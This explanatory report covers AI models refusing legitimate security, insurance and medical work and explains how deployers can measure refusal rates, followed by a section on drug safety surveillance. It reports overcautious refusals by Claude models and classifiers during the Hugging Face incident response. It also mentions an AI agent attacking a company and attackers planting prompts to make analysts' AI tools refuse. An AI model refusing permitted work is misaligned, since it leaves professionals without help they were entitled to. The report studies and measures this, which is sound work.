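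Anthropic's classifiers are the most likely cause. In *CyberDualEval*, classifiers produced 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals on security tasks. The timing also fits, because Fable 5 had returned on July 1 with a new cyber classifier that Anthropic expected to flag more harmless work. But the disclosure does not quote any error messages or refusal markers, and the models' training could also have contributed.

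The switch to GLM-5.2 doesn't show whether the model's training or the outside classifier caused the refusals, because GLM-5.2 had different weights and training and also ran without an outside classifier. Its success shows that an AI model could do the work, so the refusals withheld useful help. It doesn't show how well Opus or Fable would have done the same work, since the comparison of hours with days was between AI and manual analysis, not between two models.

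It is also unclear whether every refusal was a mistake. An attacker could use an analysis of failed exploits to improve the next attempt, and Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that could serve attack or defence. According to the Russian news report *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* (SecurityLab.ru, 2026), the safeguards treated analysing an exploit almost like using it. A timeline of a finished attack, or a list of stolen passwords that need changing, would give an attacker much less, so losing help with those tasks is a clearer off-target effect. The disclosure doesn't break the refusals down by task or mention whether the company had applied for Anthropic's verified access for security work.

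Hugging Face has an interest in what people conclude from this case because its business depends on open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has opposed American policies that would restrict them. He argued that defenders "can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, used the case to argue against limits on American models for tasks that Chinese models perform. The company was more restrained in its own disclosure, where it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

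*Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, mentions that the writer's team had recently had its "own version" of the experience, but it gives no details of the task or the model, so it adds little. Markovic (2026), in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, reported that attackers have also tried to make analysts' AI tools refuse.

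### The "safety penalty"

Bianco (2026) built a general argument on the Hugging Face case in *The safety penalty*. Bianco works for Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, which sells incident-response services. The "penalty" is the time defenders lose when safeguards meant for the general public block legitimate security work. After each refusal, an analyst has to do the task by hand, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse.

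Bianco adds that the trade used to be worthwhile because commercial models were far better than open ones. Bianco thinks open models have since closed most of the gap while the safeguards on commercial models have tightened, so security teams should seek "operational sovereignty", the final say over what their AI may do.

The first half of Bianco's argument is well supported. Campbell and colleagues, whose study Bianco cites, found that models refused legitimate defensive requests, and Saebo and colleagues found the same in newer models. Bianco's claim that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response is less well supported. Some delay is likely, since staff tried other models first, but Hugging Face did not mention one in its disclosure, and nobody has published its length.

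The effect of safeguards on attackers and defenders depends partly on how good open models are. If they match commercial models, safeguards delay defenders but barely slow attackers, who can switch to an open model. If commercial models are still clearly better, safeguards keep attackers from using the more capable models, and defenders who switch to an open model have to work with a weaker one. The open model GLM-5.2 was reportedly on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 when it came out. Fable 5 was more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gap between open and commercial models had narrowed but not closed.

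The attack is also an odd example of attackers evading safeguards. According to SecurityLab.ru, OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers for the test, so the attacking models did not have to get past them or be open-source.

Bianco suggests options that don't require every security team to build its own data centre. A team could run a model of its choice on rented cloud computers, or keep its commercial model and automatically send refused requests to a backup model it controls. Organisations in the same industry could also share the cost of a model for defensive work. Adding a backup would be the smallest change, since the team would still use the stronger commercial model for every request it doesn't refuse. The backup would need its own controls, because a malicious employee or agent could use it too. Bianco accepts that safeguards can be welcome for keeping agents in check.

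A company that sells help to security teams has a commercial reason to describe those teams' tools as unreliable. Still, Bianco's recommendation that each team start by measuring how often its models refuse requests is sensible.

### From single cases to a rate

One well-documented case is enough to disprove the claim that safeguards never block legitimate work. Hugging Face's case is the strongest of the four because the company described the task in detail, named the models in its later report and finished the work with another model. Müller's case is also valuable because it quotes the blocked phrases, so anyone with access to the same service can test them again.

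The number of published reports is very weak evidence of how common the problem is. People write to a support forum when something fails and they can't fix it, so the posts leave out deployers whose filters worked, who solved the problem alone, who gave up quietly, or who never noticed it. All four cases involve visible failures. Deployers would be much less likely to complain about a model that wrote vaguer psychiatric notes or filed claims under the wrong cause.

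Publicity also skews this set of cases. Three come from Microsoft's forum, perhaps only because that forum is public and busy. The refusals Hugging Face encountered became news because an AI agent had attacked a well-known company. Fortune, Talos, SecurityLab.ru and SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) all covered them, but these reports describe a single case.

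None of the four reports gives the number of legitimate requests the deployer sent or the number that failed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from any of them. The more than 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log were the attacker's actions, not the investigators' requests.

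## How one deployer can measure a change

A deployer can rerun the same set of professional requests, called a *fixed test panel*, whenever the model or its safeguards change. This shows how often the model fails at its work and whether an update has made failures more common. The results reflect safety training, classifiers, content filters and instructions together, so finding out which of them caused a drop in performance takes extra steps.

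### Building the panel

The best source of requests is the deployer's own log. An insurer, for example, could draw requests at random from each type of claim, including ones that the model refused or that staff abandoned. If it chose only requests that the old version had refused, almost any new version would look better, because some of those requests would succeed on a second attempt anyway. The insurer also needs to keep the attached documents, since they can cause a harmless question to fail.

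Real requests contain personal data, so the insurer needs consent to reuse them and has to remove anything that identifies a person. It can replace names, addresses and policy numbers with invented ones, but it has to keep the descriptions of injuries. If "stabbed in the neck" became "involved in an incident", the request would no longer test the safeguard.

Two professionals should then independently label each request, before seeing any responses, as one the model should answer, one it should refuse, or a borderline case. Some disagreement is normal, and it occurred among the security experts who rated requests for *CyberDualEval*. The panel needs some requests that the model should refuse, because otherwise a safeguard that had stopped working would look like an improvement.

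It also needs ordinary requests to compare against, such as a burst-pipe claim about as difficult as the stabbing claim. If a new version handles both claims worse, the model has probably become worse overall. If it handles only the stabbing claim worse, a safeguard is the more likely cause.

An existing benchmark is a poor substitute for a panel of real requests. *Design, Results and Industry Implications* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 14,430 questions written by insurance academics. Academics and industry practitioners reviewed the questions independently, and a policy team checked them for privacy and compliance problems. A deployer could copy this review process, but the questions are more like exam questions than a claims handler's requests.

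### Rerunning the panel

For each run, the deployer should record the date, the exact model ID, the platform and region, the filter settings, the full instructions and the fallback model. By default, Anthropic chooses a fallback model for each category of refusal, and its choices can change. The deployer can keep the fallback model constant by specifying it.

The requests should also reach the model the same way real work does. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found that Anthropic's command-line tool for programmers adds 17,766 characters of instructions and 30 tool descriptions to each request by default. An insurer that ran its panel through that tool would be testing a different system from the one its staff use. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, can send the requests through the API and record the details of each classifier refusal.

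When a new version arrives, the deployer should run the panel on both versions on the same day and compare the results with those it saved earlier. An insurer with 765 requests might get these invented results:

| Version and date | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Old version, last month | 8 (1%) |
| Old version, today | 8 (1%) |
| New version, today | 23 (3%) |

Here the increase came with the new version. If the old version had also refused 23 requests today, the likely cause would be something both versions share, such as the host's filter. In that case, without last month's results, the insurer would see two equal rates and conclude that nothing had changed.

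Repeating the panel too soon can distort the results. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic may also reroute an identical request, because it recognises conversations by their content. The deployer can avoid this by switching fallback off for the test or waiting more than an hour between runs.

### What to count

The main figure is the share of requests labelled "should answer" that the model refused. The deployer should count fallbacks separately, because the user still gets an answer, and note the category the classifier reported. If the fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal, so refusals may rise during busy hours even though the safeguards have not changed.

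Truncations are easy to miss. If fallback is on and the software requests complete answers instead of displaying them as the model writes, Anthropic discards the unfinished text and returns only the fallback model's answer. A panel run this way would record a fallback, while a user watching the live product would see one model stop partway and another continue.

Some refusals look like successful output. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that three Claude models returned an empty data structure because of security concerns, while an older one filled it in. Software that checked only for a valid format would have accepted the empty structure.

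To measure answer quality, professionals can compare the two versions' responses without knowing which is which. They should include only requests that both versions answered, so that refusing hard requests doesn't make the new version look better. They should also record specific errors, such as a missing injury or a wrong cause of loss, because an overall preference can hide them.

The deployer has to take measurements from real work to find out how much time staff lose, because the panel cannot show this. These could include measurements such as minutes per claim, how often staff reword a request, and the share of cases that the software passes back to them. While both versions are available, the deployer can assign new cases to one or the other at random. The two groups then contain similar cases from the same weeks, so a difference in handling time probably comes from the version.

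### How many requests the panel needs

A small panel can easily miss a real change. Suppose an insurer wants to detect a rise in refusals from 1 to 3 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of this size, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the refusal rates before and after:

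requests per version = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. For this example:

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 765

The insurer therefore needs about 765 requests for each version. Smaller changes take many more:

| Change in refusal rate | Requests needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | about 2,315 |
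| 1% to 3% | about 765 |
| 1% to 5% | about 282 |
| 10% to 20% | about 196 |

These figures apply to each group of requests that the insurer wants to check separately. With 765 requests spread over injury, fire and motor claims, it could easily miss a rise that affected only injury claims.

The formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated, but a fixed panel sends the same requests to both versions. The insurer can therefore use McNemar's test, which uses only the requests whose outcome changed. If the new version refuses everything the old one refused plus some others, about 400 requests are enough. If the two versions' refusals are unrelated, the test needs almost as many requests as the formula, so 765 is a sensible number to plan for.

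Sending 800 different requests is better than sending 100 requests eight times each. Repetition shows how consistently the model treats those 100 requests, but not how it treats others. For this reason, Huang based the margins of error on at most 18 moral dilemmas, despite making 1.35 million calls to various models.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An insurer that tested every week at the 5 per cent level would expect two or three a year even if nothing changed. It could rerun the panel to check each alarm, or test at the 1 per cent level, which would raise the number of requests from 765 to about 1,140.

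### Correcting the errors of an automated judge

Software can use markers to count refusals by Anthropic's classifiers, but a person or another model has to recognise refusals that come from safety training. An automated judge makes errors on both refusals and answers. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real refusals it recognises, and its *specificity* is the share of real answers it counts as answers.

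Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge has 90 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity, and reports that the model refused 4 per cent of requests:

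(0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 2.3%

Out of 1,000 requests, the judge labels 40 as refused, but about half of those were actually answered. Even a judge with 98 per cent specificity makes many such errors, because answers far outnumber refusals.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of the judge's accuracy, which come from responses that people have labelled. If the insurer estimated the 98 per cent from 200 real answers, that estimate alone would add a margin of about 2.2 percentage points either way, so the true refusal rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 4.5 per cent. With 2,000 real answers, the margin would shrink to about 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small trial set first, then labelling more of whichever kind of response adds more uncertainty, which here would be the answers.

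Judge errors also make a change harder to detect. This judge would measure a rise from 1 to 3 per cent as a rise from 2.9 to 4.6 per cent, so detecting it would take about 1,830 requests per version instead of 765. It may be cheaper to have staff read every response that the judge flags. In the example, they would read 40 responses out of 1,000 and remove all the false alarms. The only remaining errors would be the about two refusals that the judge missed.

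The judge may be less accurate on a new version of the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of accuracy estimates for several models assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them. If the new version refuses more politely, the judge might miss more refusals, and the model might appear to have improved. The deployer should check the judge's grades on a sample of responses from each version. The judge may also be a hosted model that changes, so the deployer should use it to regrade the saved responses when grading the new ones.

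### Watching live traffic between runs

A deployer can't rerun the panel every hour, but its software can track refusal markers, fallbacks, answer lengths and repeated attempts in everyday use. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes two common checks. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of measurements, such as this week's and last week's answer lengths. The Population Stability Index measures how much the proportions of different categories, such as motor, fire and injury claims, have changed.

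The second check matters because a change in the mix of requests can look like a change in the model. Suppose the model refuses 10 per cent of injury requests and 0.5 per cent of all others. If injury requests grow from 10 to 30 per cent of the insurer's traffic, the overall refusal rate rises from 1.45 to 3.35 per cent, even though the model treats each kind of request as before. Separate refusal rates for each type of claim would show that the model had not changed, and so would a rerun of the panel, because its mix of requests is fixed.

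The panel has the opposite weakness, because it slowly stops resembling the insurer's work as products, forms and staff habits change. The insurer can add new requests each year while keeping a core of old ones for long-term comparison.

### Unannounced changes

A model can change without getting a new name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 hosted copies of models from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words or word fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts in their averages.

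They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or about one per hosted copy every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many customers use through a hosting company. They found no changes in the 19 copies hosted by OpenAI and two changes in the four copies hosted by Microsoft. They asked some of the providers about the suspected changes, but two did not reply and two said they could not share details. None of the 37 is therefore confirmed, but the researchers set a high threshold, so they probably missed small changes more often than they reported false ones.

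This method costs about 14 cents a year for each hosted copy at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, and in tests it detected very small changes to a model's weights. It works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and it cannot distinguish new weights from new hosting software. It would also miss a change to a separate classifier if the classifier still let the letter "x" through. So if the panel's refusals rise but the probabilities stay the same, a classifier or filter is a more likely cause than new training.

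In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to refuse two moral dilemmas about veterinary work between June and August 2026. It had previously answered both, and its model ID had not changed. The model's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the list roughly halved, but a related measure stayed the same to three decimal places, so a deployer tracking only that measure would have seen no change. Huang found no announcement and could not identify the cause.

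Other studies compared fewer dates or had weaker evidence of a hidden change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They accessed the model through a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version, so a new model may explain the result. *The Dice Roll Method* cites a well-known 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions as evidence that models change without a new version name, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the 2023 study compared openly different versions.

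### Random variation

Some differences between runs are due to chance. Models usually choose each word partly at random, and their calculations can vary with the hardware and the other requests the computer is processing. Huang repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart and got the same answer 98.8 per cent of the time from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97.5 per cent from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 85.6 per cent from GPT-5.6 Luna. Those answers were short choices about moral dilemmas, so a deployer needs to measure the rate for its own tasks by running the panel twice on an unchanged version.

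Such a baseline would help to interpret results like the one in *Test Before You Deploy*, where database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests a hidden change to the provider's systems as the cause, but with one attempt a day, random variation explains the failure just as well.

Deployers used to reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default value, and the company removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its API, so its customers have to allow for the variation.

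### Pinned and retired versions

*Pinning* means requesting one exact version of a model instead of whichever is newest. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every Claude model ID refers to fixed weights, even when the ID contains no date. For some older models, Anthropic also accepts shorter names that can later point to a newer version. Google offers similar names, which always point to the latest stable model, according to Google Cloud's *model versions*. A deployer that wants comparable results should avoid such names.

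Pinning a model protects against new safety training but not against every new safeguard. Anthropic reserves the right to change its safety classifiers, sampling software and the system that directs requests without changing the model ID. It describes the effects as occasional "minor differences", but its August update to the biology classifier was meant to remove most biology fallbacks from a model whose name stayed the same.

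Providers also retire pinned versions. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, after which requests to that model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 customers, for example, got notice on September 30, 2026, and lost access on November 30. Amazon sets its own retirement dates, as does Google for the Claude models it manages itself.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but says preview models may get only about two weeks. It can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and two dated versions of GPT-4o.

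In *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece for the insurance trade, Haridas (2026) complains that short notice leaves insurers rushing to adjust their underwriting and claims systems. Sixty days is tight if busy professionals have to grade hundreds of answers. A deployer can gain time by saving the old version's complete responses before it is withdrawn, so that graders can compare them later, but it can't test the old version on new questions after that.

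The deployer should also keep the panel and results in its own files. OpenAI told customers in June 2026 that its testing service, Evals, would close on November 30, so anyone who had built a panel there had to move it.

### Several changes at once

If an insurer rewrites its instructions in the same week that it adopts a new model, it can still separate the effects by running the panel with all four combinations of old and new model and old and new instructions. This also shows whether the new instructions cause refusals only with the new model, which the insurer could miss if it tested each change on its own.

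The insurer can't do this with changes that a provider releases together, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. A panel of security requests could have measured the combined effect, and refusal markers could have shown how many blocks came from classifiers. But only Anthropic could have run the new model with the old classifiers to find out how much of the difference came from the model.

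## How drug safety surveillance finds and attributes side effects

Many symptoms that people develop while taking a medicine would have appeared anyway, and a patient who takes several medicines may have reacted to any of them. Drug regulators therefore need ways to notice possible side effects that trials missed and then find out what caused them. They call this monitoring of approved medicines *pharmacovigilance*.

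### Why trials miss some harms

Before approval, a company tests a new medicine in clinical trials, which usually compare patients who take it with patients who take a placebo or another treatment. Lakhan (2026) explains in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* that trials are usually too small and too short to reveal every harm, and that they have strict entry rules. They can therefore miss harms that are rare, take years to develop, or affect people they did not enrol.

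With *p* as the share of patients that a harm affects and *n* as the number of patients who receive the drug in the trial:

chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. Yet the drug would harm about 100 of every million people who took it. A company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case, and one case could easily be a coincidence.

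If nobody over 75 takes part in a trial, it can't show how the drug affects people of that age, however large the trial is. Some harms to a particular age group only become clear after approval. In 2025, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) assessed reports of older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live vaccine against chikungunya, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), data from its reporting database were central to the assessment, and the European Commission then started a formal review.

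### Voluntary reporting

Once a medicine is on sale, regulators depend heavily on reports of suspected side effects. Doctors and patients mostly report voluntarily, but manufacturers must by law pass on the reports they receive. In the European Union, a company has 15 days to submit a report of a serious reaction and 90 days for a less serious one. According to EMA's *Reporting suspected side effects* (2026), people should report a suspected side effect even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it. Regulators want these reports because waiting for proof would delay a warning.

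The table shows three of the largest databases.

| Database | Who runs it | Reports | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) | US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 32.8 million on drugs and biological products | March 11, 2026 |
| EudraVigilance | EMA | 31.3 million, on 17.9 million cases | December 31, 2025 |
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the World Health Organization (WHO) | More than 40 million | December 31, 2024 |

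The US system is now called AEMS, but articles written before March 2026 call it FAERS, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. AEMS is replacing seven older FDA databases, which together received about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from medicines to animal food. It also displays reports from VAERS, the US system for vaccines, which the FDA still manages jointly with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

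VigiBase, the oldest of the three, grew out of a drug monitoring programme that WHO set up in 1968. Its count in the table comes from *VigiBase*, a research article about the database. Adding the three totals would count many reports more than once, because regulators share them. EMA, for example, forwarded 658,743 reports to WHO in 2025.

Lakhan found that health professionals submitted 48.8 per cent of the US reports and consumers 48.0 per cent. However, the new system counts manufacturers' reports under health professionals, so the share that came directly from doctors is lower. The patient's age was missing from 38.5 per cent of the reports, which makes it harder to tell whether a reaction mainly affects older people.

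### Finding a signal

The databases don't record everyone who took each medicine, so analysts can't use them to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Instead, analysts check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This method is called *disproportionality analysis*. In this invented example, a database holds 2,000 reports:

| | Reports that name the reaction | Other reports | Total |
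|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 40 (*a*) | 160 (*b*) | 200 |
| All other drugs | 60 (*c*) | 1,740 (*d*) | 1,800 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides the reaction's share of reports for the drug by its share for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c* ÷ (*c* + *d*)]

PRR = (40 ÷ 200) ÷ (60 ÷ 1,800) = 20% ÷ 3.33% = 6.0

The reaction therefore appears in six times as large a share of reports about this drug as of reports about the others. If the shares had been equal, about 7 of the drug's 200 reports, rather than 40, would have named the reaction. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 4.1 to 8.7. One common rule flags a drug and reaction for review when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2, and a statistical test suggests the link is not due to chance.

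Such a result is a *signal*, meaning a possible side effect that still needs investigation. It doesn't mean that people who take the drug are six times as likely to have the reaction. If the drug has 4,000 users, 40 reports would represent 1 per cent of them, but if it has 4 million, they would represent one in 100,000. The true number of reactions is also unknown, because many people never report theirs and some people blame the wrong drug.

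The ratio also depends on how many other reports the drug has. If the drug caused less nausea and had 40 other reports instead of 160, the ratio would rise from 6.0 to 15.0, even though the same number of people had the reaction.

Raw counts are also a poor measure of danger. Humira, a medicine for arthritis and other immune diseases, had 662,612 US reports, more than any other product in Lakhan's analysis. But Lakhan warns that counts depend partly on how often doctors prescribe a drug and how long it has been on the market.

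### How reporting habits distort the ratio

Small changes in who reports what can make a signal look stronger or weaker. The table shows three such changes to the invented example, one at a time.

| Change | The drug | All other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 200 | 60 of 1,800 | 6.0 |
| Ten of the 40 reports turn out to be duplicates | 30 of 190 | 60 of 1,800 | 4.7 |
| News coverage prompts 40 more reports of the reaction | 80 of 240 | 60 of 1,800 | 10.0 |
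| Another drug adds 300 reports of the same reaction | 40 of 200 | 360 of 2,100 | 1.2 |

Duplicates arise when, for example, a patient, a doctor and a manufacturer all report the same case. Several companies may also find the same case in a medical journal and each report it. EMA has reduced that problem since 2015 by searching the literature on the companies' behalf. Many second reports on the same patient are legitimate follow-ups with new information, which is why EudraVigilance has far more reports than cases.

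Publicity, a lawsuit or a regulator's own warning can raise the ratio without any change in the drug. In the table's last row, reports of the same reaction to another drug hide the signal, because they make the reaction look common in the rest of the database. Analysts call this *masking* and can check for it by leaving out the other drug's reports.

Under-reporting changes the ratio when people report some reactions or drugs more readily than others, as they often do with new medicines or alarming symptoms. If doctors report one in ten reactions of every kind for every drug, both shares are unaffected and the ratio stays the same.

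Doctors disagree about how to get more reports of side effects. In *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, Jake Scott suggests that filling in a VAERS form during a busy clinic day puts doctors off. The Swedish physician Mikael Hoffmann does not think lack of time is the main obstacle. In *#49 Rethinking ADR reporting in clinical practice*, an episode of the podcast Drug Safety Matters, Hoffmann argues that attempts to increase reporting fail because doctors are motivated by caring for the patient in front of them. Hoffmann proposes a better way to document side effects in patients' electronic health records.

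In October 2026, the US government proposed paying doctors to report suspected vaccine injuries (Aboulenein, 2026, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). Scott objects that nobody would verify these reports, so recorded injuries would rise whether or not actual injuries did. Payment might also prompt doctors to report real cases they now leave out, but analysts would then struggle to compare the new figures with earlier ones.

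More reports would not remove *confounding*, in which something other than the drug explains the link between the drug and the event. Suppose doctors give a new asthma medicine mainly to their sickest patients. Reports about it will mention severe asthma attacks unusually often, even if the medicine prevents some of them. The FDA warns that the disease being treated, or another drug taken at the same time, may have caused any reported event.

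### From signal to decision

Specialists review the signals, and most go no further. In 2025, EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals from its database and other sources such as medical journals. That year, the EU's drug safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 from EMA and 27 from member states.

By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 signals had led the committee to recommend changes to the product information for doctors and patients. The committee considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and was still assessing another 21, and one had led to a formal review. Some signals concern a new aspect of a known side effect. For example, a 2025 signal about clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a dangerous shortage of white blood cells, led to new product information and a letter to health professionals.

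The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential safety signals. Its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that an entry means the agency is evaluating the signal, not that it has found a causal link. The agency may later decide that no action is necessary, require a label change, ask for more data, or have the drug suspended or withdrawn.

An EU pilot that had manufacturers search EudraVigilance for signals found little, even though they know their own products well. Between February 2018 and December 2025, manufacturers sent regulators 61 separate signal notifications. Regulators considered 13 valid, and only one became a confirmed signal that the safety committee assessed. A change in EU rules ended the pilot.

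### Judging a single case

*Causality assessment* asks how likely it is that a drug caused the reaction in one patient. A widely used method, the Naranjo scale, has ten questions, each of which adds or subtracts points. Four of them carry much of the argument:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Did the reaction begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 |
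| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |

An unknown answer scores 0. The other questions cover earlier reports of the same reaction, the response to a placebo, the level of the drug in the body, the effect of changing the dose, the patient's past reactions to similar drugs, and objective evidence such as a laboratory test. A total of 9 or more is "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful", the standard bands given in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026).

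Suppose a patient develops a rash after starting an antibiotic. The rash clears when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient restarts it, and the doctor finds no other cause. These answers score 7. If the doctor also saw the rash and earlier studies had linked it to the drug, the total is 9, or "definite". Without the restart, the total would be 7, or "probable". If the patient had also just changed washing powder, which could explain the rash, the total would fall from 7 to 4, or "possible".

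Restarting the drug to see whether the reaction returns provides strong evidence, but a doctor can rarely justify doing this after a serious reaction. Checking whether the reaction goes away when the patient stops taking the drug doesn't help when the harm is permanent or happens only once, as with a stroke.

Reports often lack the information that the scale requires. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had four assessors apply it to 723 US reports. The assessors scored the timing question as 0 in 99 per cent of the reports because the treatment dates were missing. None of the reports contained usable information on drug levels, dose changes or earlier reactions. The average total score was 2.51, in the "possible" band, which may reflect the quality of the reports as much as the effects of the drugs.

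The work is also slow because each combination of drug and reaction needs its own assessment. In the study by Lopez and colleagues, 215 reports contained 1,562 such combinations.

### Searching health records without pooling them

With voluntary reports, regulators have to wait for someone to suspect a side effect and report it. In *active surveillance*, they look for cases themselves, usually in records that hospitals and insurers already keep. These records also include people who took the drug and had no reaction, so regulators can estimate how often a reaction occurs, which they can't do from voluntary reports alone.

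The best-known example is the FDA's Sentinel System, which launched in full in February 2016 after a pilot. The FDA says the system drew mainly on insurance claims and at first covered at least 100 million people. In 2019, the agency began a project to add electronic health records. The Sentinel Initiative now counts about 138.7 million people whose records are still growing.

Each organisation that participates in Sentinel keeps its own patient records instead of sending them to a central store. It converts them to a shared format, the Sentinel Common Data Model, so that a diagnosis or prescription is recorded in the same way everywhere. To investigate a signal, Sentinel's operations centre sends every organisation the same program. Each runs it on its own computers and returns summary results, which the centre combines.

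An invented query compares new users of a drug with new users of an older treatment for the same disease:

| Organisation | New drug: users | New drug: cases | Older drug: users | Older drug: cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 40,000 | 12 | 60,000 | 6 |
| Insurer B | 25,000 | 7 | 30,000 | 3 |
| Hospital group C | 35,000 | 11 | 60,000 | 6 |
| Total | 100,000 | 30 | 150,000 | 15 |

The rate is 30 cases per 100,000 users of the new drug and 10 per 100,000 users of the older one, so the new drug's users have three times the risk, with 20 additional cases per 100,000. A regulator can weigh those additional cases against the drug's benefits, but cannot do this with a reporting ratio.

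The comparison can still mislead because doctors chose who got which drug. If they gave the new one to sicker patients, some of the 20 extra cases may be due to the disease. Analysts can adjust for age, other illnesses and other medicines, but insurance claims rarely record factors like smoking or diet. Claims may also list a wrong diagnosis or omit medicines bought without a prescription.

Active surveillance supplements voluntary reports, which often give analysts the idea of what to look for. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes Sentinel as complementing the FDA's other monitoring. By the programme's own count, more than 120 of Sentinel's drug studies have contributed to the agency's regulatory actions or discussions since 2016, though contributing to a discussion is an easy standard to meet.

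### A quick success and a long delay

In July 1999, the CDC reported 15 cases from VAERS of infants with intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. All had received RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. According to Scott's account for CIDRAP, the CDC said the evidence suggested a causal link but did not establish one, and recommended postponing further doses while it investigated. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

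Fifteen reports were enough to pause the vaccinations, but only the comparison studies showed that the vaccine was responsible. A blocked bowel is rare in infants and hard to overlook, so a doctor who saw one soon after a vaccination had reason to report it.

The heart risk of rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, took much longer to establish. The FDA approved the drug in May 1999. In 2000, VIGOR, a trial in about 8,000 arthritis patients, found more heart attacks among those who took rofecoxib than among those who took naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that rofecoxib harmed the heart or that naproxen protected it. Merck favoured the second explanation. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the placebo-controlled trial APPROVe found that rofecoxib roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

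Voluntary reports are poorly suited to detecting heart attacks caused by a painkiller for arthritis, because heart attacks are already common among older people with the condition. If 1 per cent of these patients normally have a heart attack each year and a drug doubles the risk, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see about one heart attack a year instead of one every two years. Few doctors would notice the difference, and even fewer would attribute it to the drug.

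Regulators can require companies to do further studies after approval, but the results often come late. Hilzenrath (September 2026) reported in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of these studies were behind schedule. Meanwhile, doctors may keep prescribing a drug for years before anyone knows whether the suspected harm is real.

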